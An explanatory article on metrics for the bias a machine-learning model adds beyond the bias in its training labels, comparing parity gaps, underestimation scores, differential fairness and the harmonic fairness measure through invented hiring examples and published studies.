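# Measuring the bias a learning procedure adds to the bias in its training data

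## Bias in the data and bias from the learning procedure

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Its rules usually come from a learning procedure, which adjusts a model until its outputs closely match the recorded outcomes of past cases, called the training data. If the training data favour one group of people over another, the trained model can reproduce, reduce or increase the disparity. Researchers have proposed several measures that compare the disparity before and after learning to estimate how much of it the learning procedure added.

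The features of a case are the facts that the model receives, such as a job applicant's experience and education. The label is the outcome recorded in the data. It reflects what somebody decided or observed, possibly unfairly, so it may not be the truth about the person. The prediction is the outcome that the trained model gives. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, by which researchers divide people into groups when they measure bias. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write X for the features, Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the sensitive attribute, and use 1 for the favourable outcome.

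### A hiring record and three models

An invented record covers 200 job applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Recruiters gave the label "hire" to 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share that receives the favourable outcome, so in the labels it is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Three models trained on this record then make predictions for the same 200 people.

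| | Men, "hire" | Women, "hire" | Gap | Added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | |
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The gap of 0.20 in the labels is the inherited bias. Added bias is computed here as the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. Model B's added bias is above zero, which is usually called bias amplification. Model C rejects everyone, which removes the inherited gap but makes the model useless.

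### The ordinary fairness criteria

The fourth column of the table gives the most common measure of disparity in predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman). Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. The measure does not use the labels. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. They also point out that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. A model that copied every label in the hiring record, for example, would have a gap of 0.20.

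Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same label. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) both for y = 1 (equal true-positive rates) and for y = 0 (equal false-positive rates). Suppose that Model B's 70 men include all 60 whom the recruiters chose, and that its 30 women all come from the chosen 40. The true-positive rate is then 1 for men and 0.75 for women, and the false-positive rate is 10/40 = 0.25 for men and 0 for women, so Model B fails both conditions. Model A passes if it copies the labels, but selecting the same totals of 60 men and 40 women does not guarantee that it passes. If the recruiters turned down 20 of Model A's 60 men, the men's true-positive rate drops to 0.67 and their false-positive rate rises to 0.50, while the gap stays at 0.20 and the added bias at zero.

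Predictive parity conditions on the prediction instead of the label. Among people with the prediction "hire", the share whose label is also "hire" must be the same in each group, or P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = man) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = woman). *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gives a stricter version, predictive value parity, which also requires the equivalent for negative predictions. Under the supposition above, Model B predicts "hire" for 70 men, 60 of whom have the label "hire" (0.86), and for 30 women, all of whom have that label (1.00).

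Individual fairness compares individuals rather than groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formulate it as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d is the distance between two people for the task at hand, M(x) gives the probabilities of the outcomes for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. This means that similar people must have similar chances of each outcome. Choosing d is hard because somebody has to decide which people count as similar. Dwork and colleagues want that choice to be public and open to revision.

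Model C meets demographic parity, equalized odds and individual fairness because it treats everyone identically. Both papers acknowledge that such trivial solutions exist and therefore combine their criterion with a penalty for bad decisions. Model C would incur a large penalty for errors, because it agrees with the recruiters on only 100 of the 200 applicants.

All four criteria can be checked on a model's predictions without measuring the disparity in the labels. Equalized odds and predictive parity do use the labels, but as the correct answer for each person. A separate family of measures therefore exists for the bias a learning procedure adds.

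### Who needs which number

Under Model B, 30 in 100 women and 70 in 100 men get the job. This gap in predictions matters equally to a woman applying to the employer whether the recruiters or the software produced it. The same is true for an employer deciding whether to use the model at all.

Someone who has to repair the system also needs to know where the bias came from. Bian and Luo (2024), in *Measuring Model-Induced Discrimination via Efficient Fairness Approximation*, sort the available repairs by whether they act on the training data, the training itself, or the finished model's outputs. Model A's training worked as intended, so the place to look is the recruiters' record. Half of Model B's gap of 0.40 appeared during learning, and inspecting the recruiters' past decisions would not explain that half. Bian and Luo argue for measuring the two sources of bias separately on these practical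 grounds, and they warn that a model with no added bias can still be unfair, as Model A is.

The amount of added bias is only a rough guide to the source of the problem, however, and the easiest fix may be elsewhere. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained a model to score pupils' answers in a California science test. Native and fluent English speakers got the top score more often than English learners did, and the model widened that difference by about 3.4 to 9.0 percent on the five test items studied. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the training, which gives little weight to a group as rare as high-scoring English learners. But their fix was to add artificial high-scoring answers, written in the style of English learners, to the training data, and this reduced the added bias on four of the five items.

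Lawyers have a different reason to want the split. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use it against two common views of risk scores in the courts: that software is a neutral improvement on human judgement, and that it merely mirrors human prejudice. They took a public dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, and trained a standard statistical model on it. In the dataset the ratio between the groups' rates of "high risk" was 0.48, where 1 would mean equal rates, and in the new model's predictions it was about 0.38. By their own conversion, Black defendants went from 2.07 times to 2.66 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. (The article's text describes the division the other way round, but only this reading fits its arithmetic.)

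One weakness of the comparison is that its data are already the output of software. The label "high risk" meant a COMPAS score of six or more out of ten. So the inherited bias of 0.48 is a property of COMPAS's ratings, and the further drop measures the bias a second model added when it learned from them. The comparison does not measure how much bias COMPAS added to the bias in police and court decisions.

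### Three sources of unfairness

*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) is an early attempt to sort unfairness by its source. It starts from a puzzle in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women do, a gap of 0.19. Earlier researchers had trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each outcome, on this dataset, and the gap in its predictions was about 0.34. When they withheld sex from the model, the gap was still 0.28, because other features carry information about a person's sex.

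Kamishima and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Prejudice** is a statistical dependence between the sensitive attribute and either the outcome or the other features. It is direct if the model uses the attribute itself. It is indirect if the outcome depends on the attribute all the same, for example through home addresses in a segregated city. A latent prejudice links the attribute to other features without reaching the outcome.
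- **Negative legacy** is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. A bank that has long refused minority applicants without assessing them will have few records of minority customers who repaid, and some of its recorded refusals will be wrong.
- **Underestimation** is the state of a model that has not fully learned the data because the training set is finite. Such a model can make decisions more unfair than those in the sample it learned from, though nobody intended it.

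Negative legacy is bias in the data, and underestimation is bias from the learning procedure. Prejudice is harder to classify, because a dependence between sex and the prediction may come from either source.

They also gave two of the causes a number. For indirect prejudice they use the mutual information between outcome and sensitive attribute, which is zero when knowing a person's sex is no help in guessing the outcome. For underestimation they use the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between two probability distributions, here the distribution of outcome and sex in the training data, p, and the one the model produces, q:

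underestimation index = √(1 − Σ √(p(y, s) · q(y, s))),

where the sum runs over every combination of outcome y and group s. In the hiring example there are four combinations. The labels put 0.30 of all applicants under "man, hire", 0.20 under "man, reject", 0.20 under "woman, hire" and 0.30 under "woman, reject". For Model B the shares are 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. The sum comes to 0.9945 and the index to 0.07.

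The prejudice index is 0.02, 0.08 and 0 for Models A, B and C, which ranks them in the same order as the gaps in their predictions. The underestimation index is 0, 0.07 and 0.54. It does compare the model with its data, as a measure of added bias must, but it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish adding bias from reducing it. Model C has by far the highest value because its predictions moved far from the labels, even though they moved towards equality.

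Their experiments on the Adult data gave results similar to those of the three invented models. Logistic regression, another standard classifier, left the gap at 0.189 and was right in 85.1 percent of cases. Naive Bayes widened the gap to 0.332 and was right in 82.2 percent. Kamishima and colleagues then trained logistic regression with a penalty on the prejudice index. At the strongest setting, the gap shrank to 0.010 and accuracy fell to 76.9 percent. Roughly 76 percent of the people in the data have the lower income, so a model that predicted low income for everyone would be almost as accurate, and the penalised model was close to Model C. Its underestimation index was 0.191, well above the 0.068 of naive Bayes, even though naive Bayes had widened the gap.

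### From underestimation to bias amplification

Later papers kept only some of the 2012 terms. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, kept negative legacy and underestimation as the two main sources of bias and left out prejudice. In their view, bias comes from the data in most cases, but most fairness research avoids the question of where bias comes from by aiming for fair outcomes whatever the source. O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, use the term "underprediction bias" and contrast data bias with an algorithmic bias that can arise even from unbiased data.

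The term "bias amplification" became common through work on images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training pictures of cooking and in 16 percent of the model's predictions. Bian and Luo have used the terms "extra" bias and "model-induced" bias. Their measure, harmonic fairness via manifolds (HFM), treats cases as points in a space and compares distances between groups instead of rates.

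Researchers still use "algorithmic bias" and "amplification" inconsistently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies testing a model on the wrong population as "algorithmic bias", although training does not add that mistake. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), a study of a language model for medical notes, counts a finding as amplification when the difference between groups in the model is in a different direction from the difference in the notes. Most other researchers would call that a reversal.

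### The assumption behind every measure

Measuring added bias requires a figure for the disparity that existed before learning, so it is possible only if that disparity can be determined. Zhao and colleagues take the figure from the training set, assuming that the test images follow the same distribution. Bian and Luo take it from the distance between the two groups in the labelled data. Researchers disagree about which reference is right, and negative legacy makes the choice harder because, as Kamishima and colleagues note, unfair labels are difficult to detect from the training data alone.

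In the hiring example, the choice changes every result. Suppose an impartial panel reviewed the applications and found that 60 of the women, not 40, should have been labeled "hire". The gap before learning is zero when measured against the panel's labels. Each model's added bias then equals the gap in its predictions, which is +0.20 for Model A, +0.40 for Model B and 0 for Model C.

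## Comparing gaps in predictions with gaps in the recorded labels

The simplest measure of added bias is the one already applied to the hiring record, the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. If p is the share of a group that has the favourable label, and q the share that has the favourable prediction, then

added bias = (q_men − q_women) − (p_men − p_women).

An auditor can make this comparison using only the recorded labels, the predictions and each person's group, without access to the model's internals.

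Wang and colleagues, who used this formula for the science test, note that a negative value can mean either a smaller disparity or a reversed one. Suppose a model hires 40 of the men and 60 of the women. Its gap is −0.20 and its added bias is −0.40, but the disparity is as large as in the recorded labels and now favors women. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, compare the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so by their rule this model does not amplify bias. It is safer to report both gaps along with the difference between them.

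### Differences and ratios

Many researchers compare the two groups' rates with a ratio instead of a difference. Disparate impact is the disadvantaged group's favourable rate divided by the advantaged group's. It is 40/60 = 0.67 in the hiring record and 30/70 = 0.43 under Model B. US guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The COMPAS comparison by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also used ratios.

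Differences and ratios can give different answers about whether a model added bias. For example, if a stricter model hires only 30 men and 15 women, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, so the added bias is −0.05. But the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50, which means a man's chance of being hired rises from one and a half times a woman's to double.

This probably explains why two results on the Adult census data seem to conflict. Kamishima and colleagues found that logistic regression left the gap between men and women almost unchanged. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) used ratios and concluded that logistic regression made the disparity worse.

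Their study was an early one to compare labels with predictions and also estimate how precise the figures were. In the recorded incomes of about 48,000 people, the ratio was 0.36 for women against men (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38) and 0.60 for non-white against white people (0.57 to 0.64). They then trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting (which combines many small trees) and a neural network. They trained each model on nine tenths of the data and used it to predict the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. All four models produced a lower ratio than the labels for sex, and all but the decision tree did for ethnic origin. Neither training on equal numbers of men and women nor withholding sex from the models made much difference.

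The two findings are compatible if the models predict fewer high incomes than the data contain. If a model predicted a high income for 25 percent of men and 6 percent of women, instead of the recorded 30 and 11 percent, the gap would still be 0.19, but the ratio would drop from 0.37 to 0.24. This may have happened, because Besse and colleagues report that their models recognised low incomes much more reliably than high ones, and that this imbalance was stronger for women. The two teams also prepared the data differently, which may account for some of the conflict.

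Besse and colleagues criticize most researchers for reporting disparate impact without a confidence interval. They calculate their own interval with a large-sample formula, and it agreed almost perfectly with the interval from 1,000 random resamplings of the data. On a smaller dataset of German loan decisions, the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the measured ratio of 0.77 does not clearly breach the 0.8 rule. These intervals describe only the disparity in the labels. To assess how the disparity changed between labels and predictions, Besse and colleagues relied on comparing plots of the ten repetitions.

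### The underestimation score

Cunningham and Delany look at the disadvantaged group alone. Their underestimation score divides its predicted favourable outcomes by its recorded ones:

underestimation score = q_women / p_women.

Model B selects 30 women where the recruiters chose 40, so its score is 0.75. Model A scores 1 and Model C scores 0. The score doesn't depend on whether individual predictions are right, and a model can be accurate overall and still score badly. Cunningham and Delany trained a deliberately simple model on the Adult data. It was right in 85 percent of cases, but it predicted a high income for 6 percent of women when 11 percent had one, which gives a score of about 0.55.

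The score does not measure a disparity because it leaves out the other group. A model that hires 45 men and 30 women also scores 0.75, but it has cut both groups by a quarter, and the gap has shrunk to 0.15. A model that hires 80 men and 40 women has a perfect score of 1 and a gap of 0.40. Cunningham and Delany warn that a good score does not rule out bias against the group. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Using Pareto Simulated Annealing to Address Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning*, repeat the warning, although they use the score as a training target. They searched for versions of logistic regression that combined high accuracy with a score of 1, and came close to it on three datasets. A model that reaches this target on the Adult data predicts a high income for women as often as the census recorded one, so women's rate stays at 11 percent.

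Computing the score for both groups gives a measure of added bias. The ratio in the predictions equals the ratio in the labels multiplied by the ratio of the women's score to the men's. For Model B, this is 0.67 × 0.75/1.17 = 0.43.

The score also depends on which outcome one counts. Cunningham and Delany applied it to records of reoffending, where a small decision tree predicted too few repeat offenders among white defendants. The score for white defendants was below 1, which was an advantage here because defendants want to avoid the label "will reoffend".

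### The underestimation index

Kamishima and colleagues' underestimation index, the Hellinger distance from the previous section, uses both groups and both outcomes. They chose this distance over the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence can be infinite. It would be infinite for Model C, which never predicts "hire" although half of the applicants are labeled "hire".

Because the index has no sign, opposite changes can produce almost the same value. If Model D hires 50 men and 50 women, closing the gap completely, its index is 0.071. The index is 0.074 for Model B, which doubled the gap. The same thing happened in Kamishima and colleagues' experiments with a version of naive Bayes that earlier researchers had modified to remove the disparity between men and women. The modified version brought the gap down to −0.002, but its index of 0.082 was higher than that of ordinary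 naive Bayes, which had widened the gap.

### The change in differential fairness

Both the gap and the ratio compare two groups on one outcome. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, wanted a measure for many groups at once, including combinations such as Black women. They call a model ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of groups i and j,

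e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε.

Each outcome has a ratio of its highest group rate to its lowest, and the smallest ε that works is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio. An ε of zero means all groups have identical rates. An ε of 0.223 corresponds to applying the 0.8 rule to every outcome, not only the favourable one.

The same calculation works on labels, and the added bias is ε for the predictions minus ε for the labels. In the hiring record, men are 1.5 times as likely as women to be labeled "hire", and women are 1.5 times as likely as men to be labeled "reject", so ε is ln 1.5 = 0.405. In Model B's predictions, both ratios are 7/3, so ε is 0.847. The added bias is 0.442, which means the relative disparity has grown by a factor of e^0.442 = 1.56.

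| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women hired | 60, 40 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Change in the gap | 0 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Underestimation score, women | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Underestimation index | 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Change in differential fairness | 0 | +0.44 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The change in the gap and the change in differential fairness are each the same for Model C, which hires nobody, and Model D, which hires equal numbers from each group, but the underestimation score differs between the two models.

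Checking every outcome matters when the favourable outcome is common. Foulds and colleagues give an invented example of university admissions in which four combinations of gender and race have admission rates of 93, 87, 73 and 69 percent. The highest rate is 1.35 times the lowest. The rejection rates run from 7 to 31 percent, a factor of about 4.5, which sets ε at 1.51. For gender alone ε is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87. They prove that splitting people into finer groups never lowers ε, so a limit on ε for the combined groups also holds for each broader group. The proof doesn't apply to the added bias, because finer groups can raise ε more in the labels than in the predictions, so the difference between the two can rise or fall.

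As a maximal variant, the measure uses only the highest and lowest rates, so it also does not capture changes to the groups between them. Suppose three groups have favourable rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 in the labels, and a model lowers the middle group's rate to 0.30. The highest and lowest rates are unchanged, so ε stays at ln 2 and the added bias is zero, even though the middle group has lost two fifths of its favourable outcomes.

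Foulds and colleagues tested the measure with neural networks on the Adult and COMPAS data, and their results depend heavily on how one counts predictions. A "hard" count uses the model's final yes-or-no decisions, while a "soft" count adds up the probabilities behind them. An ordinary network added bias by either count: 0.266 (soft) and 0.210 (hard) on Adult, and 0.233 (soft) and 0.351 (hard) on COMPAS. They then trained a network with a penalty on any ε above the level in the data. On COMPAS its added bias was −0.130 by the soft count and +0.338 by the hard count. The penalty reduced the bias in the probabilities, which it was designed to change, but barely reduced the bias in the decisions. A cut-off can cause this by turning small differences into large ones. If a model gives every man a probability of 0.52 and every woman 0.48, the soft gap is 0.04, but with a cut-off at 0.50 the hard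 gap is 1. The hard count is more relevant wherever software or an official applies a fixed cut-off, because it measures the decisions people receive.

Foulds and colleagues describe ε for the predictions and the added part as informal "upper and lower bounds" on a system's unfairness, for cases where nobody knows how much of the recorded disparity is unjust. For Model B the bounds are 0.847 and 0.442. The higher figure applies if the whole disparity in the labels is unjust, and the lower one if none of it is. These bounds hold only if the just disparity lies between zero and the recorded one. If the women in the hiring record were better qualified than the men, Model B's unfairness would exceed the upper bound.

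### Added bias and the gap in predictions

Rearranging the formula for the change in the gap gives

gap in predictions = gap in labels + added bias.

A model that adds no bias can therefore have a gap of any size. Model D has no gap because its added bias of −0.20 cancels the inherited 0.20. Any model that meets demographic parity has changed the disparity it learned from, unless there was none. The same sum holds for ε, but not for the underestimation score or index.

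Equalized odds has a less obvious connection with added bias. Suppose a model meets it, with a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f that are the same for men and women. A group's favourable predictions come from two sources: people with the favourable label, whom the model accepts at rate t, and everyone else, whom it accepts at rate f. Hence

q = t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (t − f)·p.

Subtracting the women's version from the men's removes the lone f and leaves

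gap in predictions = (t − f) × gap in labels.

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so t − f is at most 1, and the predicted gap cannot be larger than the recorded one. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the model hires 58 men and 42 women. The predicted gap is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the added bias is −0.04. Errors made at equal rates narrow the gap because the group with more favourable labels loses more of them. Yeom and Tschantz prove the same result for any number of outcomes. They state it for labels that accurately record what the model ought to predict, because a model can meet equalized odds on biased labels and still exaggerate the true difference between the groups.

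Any model with positive added bias, such as Model B, therefore violates equalized odds. But a model can also violate equalized odds without adding bias.

Predictive value parity works in the opposite direction. Let a be the share of people with the favourable label among those the model accepts, and r the share among those it rejects, both equal for men and women. The same steps with labels and predictions swapped give

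gap in labels = (a − r) × gap in predictions,

so now the predicted gap cannot be smaller than the recorded one. If a = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the recorded gap of 0.20 becomes a predicted gap of 0.25. Yeom and Tschantz show that there is no upper limit short of the maximum. In the hiring example, a model could accept practically every man and reject practically every woman. About 60 percent of the people it accepted would have the label "hire", and about 40 percent of those it rejected. With a few carefully chosen exceptions in each group, these shares could be equal for men and women. The model would pass the test with a gap close to 1. A developer who wants to avoid bias amplification therefore gets a guarantee from equalized odds and none from predictive value parity.

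### Which errors produce the added bias

The change in the gap also splits into kinds of error. Within a group, let FP be the share of all members whom the model accepts against a negative label, and FN the share whom it rejects against a positive one. False positives raise the predicted rate above the recorded rate and false negatives lower it, so q − p = FP − FN. Substituting this for each group gives

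added bias = (FP_men − FP_women) + (FN_women − FN_men).

As supposed earlier, Model B accepts all 60 men whom the recruiters chose plus 10 other men, and it rejects 10 of the 40 chosen women. FP is 0.10 for men and 0 for women, and FN is 0 for men and 0.10 for women. Half of the added bias of 0.20 comes from accepting men the recruiters had not chosen, and half comes from rejecting women they had chosen. The total alone doesn't show this split, which matters because the two halves need different remedies.

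These shares differ from the error rates in equalized odds because they divide the number of errors by the size of the whole group, not by the number of people in it with a given label. For example, if the false-positive rate is 0.1 in both groups, FP is 0.04 for men and 0.06 for women, because 40% of men and 60% of women have a negative label.

The split comes from Wang and colleagues' study of automated scoring, where the favourable outcome is the top score. They adapted their measure from directional bias amplification, which concerns links between groups and labels. They used short science answers by eighth-grade pupils, which human raters had marked 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14 percent of the answers, and in a typical test item fewer than 4 percent of English learners' answers earned a 2. Wang and colleagues chose five items with roughly 200,000 answers each to have enough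 high-scoring English learners for a reliable test. They then trained BERT, a widely used language model, on only 1 percent of the training answers to imitate items with fewer answers, and repeated the training ten times with different random starting points.

On average, the gap in top scores widened by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. All five results were statistically significant, but individual training runs varied a great deal. On the fourth item, the mean was 1.56 points and the standard deviation 1.26, so a single run could easily have shown no added bias.

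Wang and colleagues expected the models to give other pupils more false top scores and to deny English learners more true ones. However, only the sum of these two differences has to be positive, and they report the sum without the separate error shares. There is some reason to doubt that English learners were denied more true top scores, because a group's FN cannot exceed the share of the group that earned the top score, and that share is tiny for English learners. If 20 percent of the other pupils had earned the top score, the model would have to miss high-scoring English learners at more than five times the rate of other high scorers for English learners to have the larger FN. Much of the added bias may therefore come from undeserved top scores for pupils who write fluently.

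Wang and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, produces artificial answers by using a larger language model to rewrite other pupils' top answers in the style of English learners. A second model filters out rewrites that don't resemble real pupils' work. They compared 20 of these artificial answers per item with 20 real ones, 20 copies of answers already in the training set, and 20 paraphrases. The figures are the average added bias in percentage points.

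| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra answers | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Real answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| Copies | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Paraphrases | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 |
| BRIDGE | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE did about as well as real answers or better on most items, and overall accuracy barely changed. The improvements were clearest on items 1 and 5, where Wang and colleagues found them statistically significant. No method helped on item 4, and the two that reused existing answers made the results worse.

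They also measured added bias in the average score, by comparing the gap between the groups' mean scores in the model's output with the same gap in the human marks. This measure can disagree with the one based on top scores. On item 3, the model trained with BRIDGE slightly narrowed the gap in mean scores but slightly widened the gap in top scores. A school that awards places for top scores would therefore judge the model differently from one that ranks pupils by average score.

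### Equal rates, wrong people

In each group the split depends on FP minus FN, so errors of opposite kinds can cancel. Suppose Model A copies the recruiters' decisions on the men but hires 40 of the 60 women they rejected and none of the 40 they chose. It still hires 60 men and 40 women. The underestimation score is 1, and the change in the gap, the underestimation index and the change in differential fairness are all zero, exactly as if the model had copied every label. Yet the model disagrees with the recruiters about 80 of the 100 women, with FP and FN for women both at 0.40.

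Yeom and Tschantz describe a more extreme case. Half of each group deserves the favourable outcome, and a model classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. Both groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, so the predictions show no disparity. Checking for equalized odds would reveal the problem in both this model and the altered Model A, because each has very different true-positive rates for its two groups. Comparing overall error rates is less reliable. If half of each group deserves the favourable outcome and a model gives it to every man and no woman, it is wrong about half of the men and half of the women. The error rates are equal even though the gap in favourable outcomes has grown from zero to 1.

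## Comparing distances between groups: the maximal and averaged harmonic fairness measures

The harmonic fairness measure (HFM) of Bian and Luo uses distances between individuals rather than group rates. For each person, it uses the distance to the most similar person in the other group, where similarity covers both the features and the outcome. If a man and a woman have similar features and the same label, but the model gives them different predictions, the distance between them grows. HFM compares the distance between the groups before and after the predictions replace the labels.

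### People as points

Bian and Luo treat each person as a point whose coordinates are the person's non-sensitive features followed by the outcome. The distance between two people is the ordinary straight-line distance,

d = √((x₁ − x₁′)² + … + (xₖ − xₖ′)² + (y − y′)²),

where x₁ to xₖ are one person's features, y is that person's outcome, and the primed letters belong to the other person.

The idea comes from individual fairness. Bian and Luo picture each group as a manifold, a surface that looks flat from close up, on which the group's members lie. They argue that the unprivileged group's surface should be as close as possible to the privileged group's. The formulas use only the members' positions, so they don't require the shape of either surface.

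In an invented example, four job applicants are each represented by a point (test score, label), where a label of 1 means "hire". The men are Tom (0.2, 0) and Ben (0.8, 1), and the women are Ann (0.3, 0) and Eve (0.7, 1). A model agrees with the labels for Tom, Ben and Ann but wrongly rejects Eve, which moves her point to (0.7, 0).

### The Hausdorff distance

To get from distances between people to a distance between groups, Bian and Luo use the Hausdorff distance, a standard way of measuring how far apart two sets of points are. It takes three steps:

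1. For each person, find the nearest person in the other group and note the distance.
2. Within each group, keep the largest of these distances. It belongs to the member who is furthest from any counterpart.
3. Of the two numbers that remain, one for each group, take the larger.

As a formula, with S₁ for the privileged group and S₀ for the other,

D = max { max over s in S₀ of [min over t in S₁ of d(s, t)], max over t in S₁ of [min over s in S₀ of d(s, t)] }.

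Bian and Luo write D for the distance computed with the labels and D_f for the same distance computed with model f's predictions. The table gives the result of the first step for the four applicants.

| | Point with label | Nearest distance | Point with prediction | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | (0.2, 0) | 0.1 | (0.2, 0) | 0.1 |
| Ben | (0.8, 1) | 0.1 | (0.8, 1) | 1.005 |
| Ann | (0.3, 0) | 0.1 | (0.3, 0) | 0.1 |
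| Eve | (0.7, 1) | 0.1 | (0.7, 0) | 0.5 |

With the labels, everyone has a counterpart 0.1 away, so D = 0.1. With the predictions, Eve is still the closest woman to Ben, but their outcomes now differ, so she is √(0.1² + 1²) = 1.005 away. Eve's nearest man is now Tom, whom the model also rejects, at a distance of 0.5. The second step gives 1.005 for the men and 0.5 for the women, and the third gives D_f = 1.005.

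*Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian, Luo and Xu, 2024) gives two reasons for choosing the Hausdorff distance. The first is that a two-valued attribute splits the data into separate parts of a space that meets the mathematical conditions for using it. This reason is weak, because the Hausdorff distance exists for any two non-empty sets in a space with a distance, even if they overlap. The second reason, which explains the design better, is that the Hausdorff distance protects an auditor from an overly optimistic result. It is the largest distance from any person to their nearest counterpart in the other group, so one person with no similarly treated counterpart is enough to keep it large, however many others are well matched.

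### The original measure and its values

The original version of HFM is the relative change in the distance:

HFM = D_f / D − 1.

For the four applicants it is 1.005/0.1 − 1 = 9.05. The demographic parity gap goes from 0 to 0.5, because one man and one woman have favourable labels but the model hires one man and no women.

*Study of FAIR ML Models from a Theoretical Perspective* (Bian, 2024), a set of seminar slides, describes the aim as measuring the discrimination that a model adds to any already in the data. The slides also describe D_f as reflecting the "extra biases" from the algorithm. This is imprecise, because a model that copies every label adds no bias, yet its D_f equals D, which may be large. Only a comparison of D_f with D could measure added bias.

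Bian and Luo interpret the values as follows:

- **Zero** means that the model adds no bias to what the data held.
- **A positive value** means that the groups are further apart in the predictions than in the labels, so the model adds bias.
- **A negative value** means that the model reduces the bias in the data. The lowest possible value is −1, when D_f is zero and D is not.
- **An infinite value** arises when D is zero and D_f is not. Bian and Luo describe such a model as giving different outputs for identical data with different sensitive attributes.

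If both distances are zero, the ratio has no value, and Bian and Luo set HFM to zero by convention.

A model that hires nobody scores well on HFM, as Model C did on the parity gap. If the model rejected Ben as well as Eve, everyone would again have a counterpart 0.1 away, and HFM would be zero.

The distance D is easiest to interpret when the two groups contain exactly the same combinations of features. Bian and Luo point out that a positive D then guarantees that at least two people with identical features but different sensitive attributes have different labels. In most data the groups' features also differ, and this contributes to D. All of the 0.1 in the applicants' labels comes from their test scores, not the recruiters' decisions. Calling D the bias in the data therefore treats every difference in qualifications between the groups as bias.

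Bian and Luo found many zeros and some negative values in their experiments, and they leave open how to interpret them. Part of the answer follows from the definition, under which a model that plainly treats one group worse can still have a zero or negative value.

### Distances compared with the parity gap

Bian and Luo argue that HFM reflects both individual and group fairness because it builds a distance between groups out of distances between individuals. A variation on the example supports them. Suppose the model hires Ann and rejects Eve, the opposite of their labels, and copies the labels for the men. Each sex still has one hire, so the parity gap is zero in both the labels and the predictions, and the added bias measured by rates is also zero. But everyone's nearest counterpart with the same outcome is now 0.5 away instead of 0.1, so HFM is 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4. The model hires a low-scoring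 woman and a high-scoring man, and comparing hiring rates cannot reveal this difference in treatment.

The sign of HFM shows whether the distance grew or shrank, but not which group benefits, so an auditor also needs the parity gap. If the model copies every label except Ann's and wrongly hires her, two women and one man are hired. The distances are the same as when the model wrongly rejected Eve, though they belong to different people, and HFM is again 9.05. The parity gap is 0.5 in favour of women when Ann is wrongly hired and 0.5 in favour of men when Eve is wrongly rejected.

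### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

The coordinates do not include the sensitive attribute, which serves only to split people into groups. The first version of *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?* (Bian and Luo, 2024) uses only the non-sensitive features in the formulas for both D and D_f. According to ApproxBias' *Getting started*, their software builds the points for D from the non-sensitive features and the label, and the points for D_f from the same features and the prediction. When the data contain several sensitive attributes, the software leaves all of them out, so race, for example, has no direct effect on the distance between men and women.

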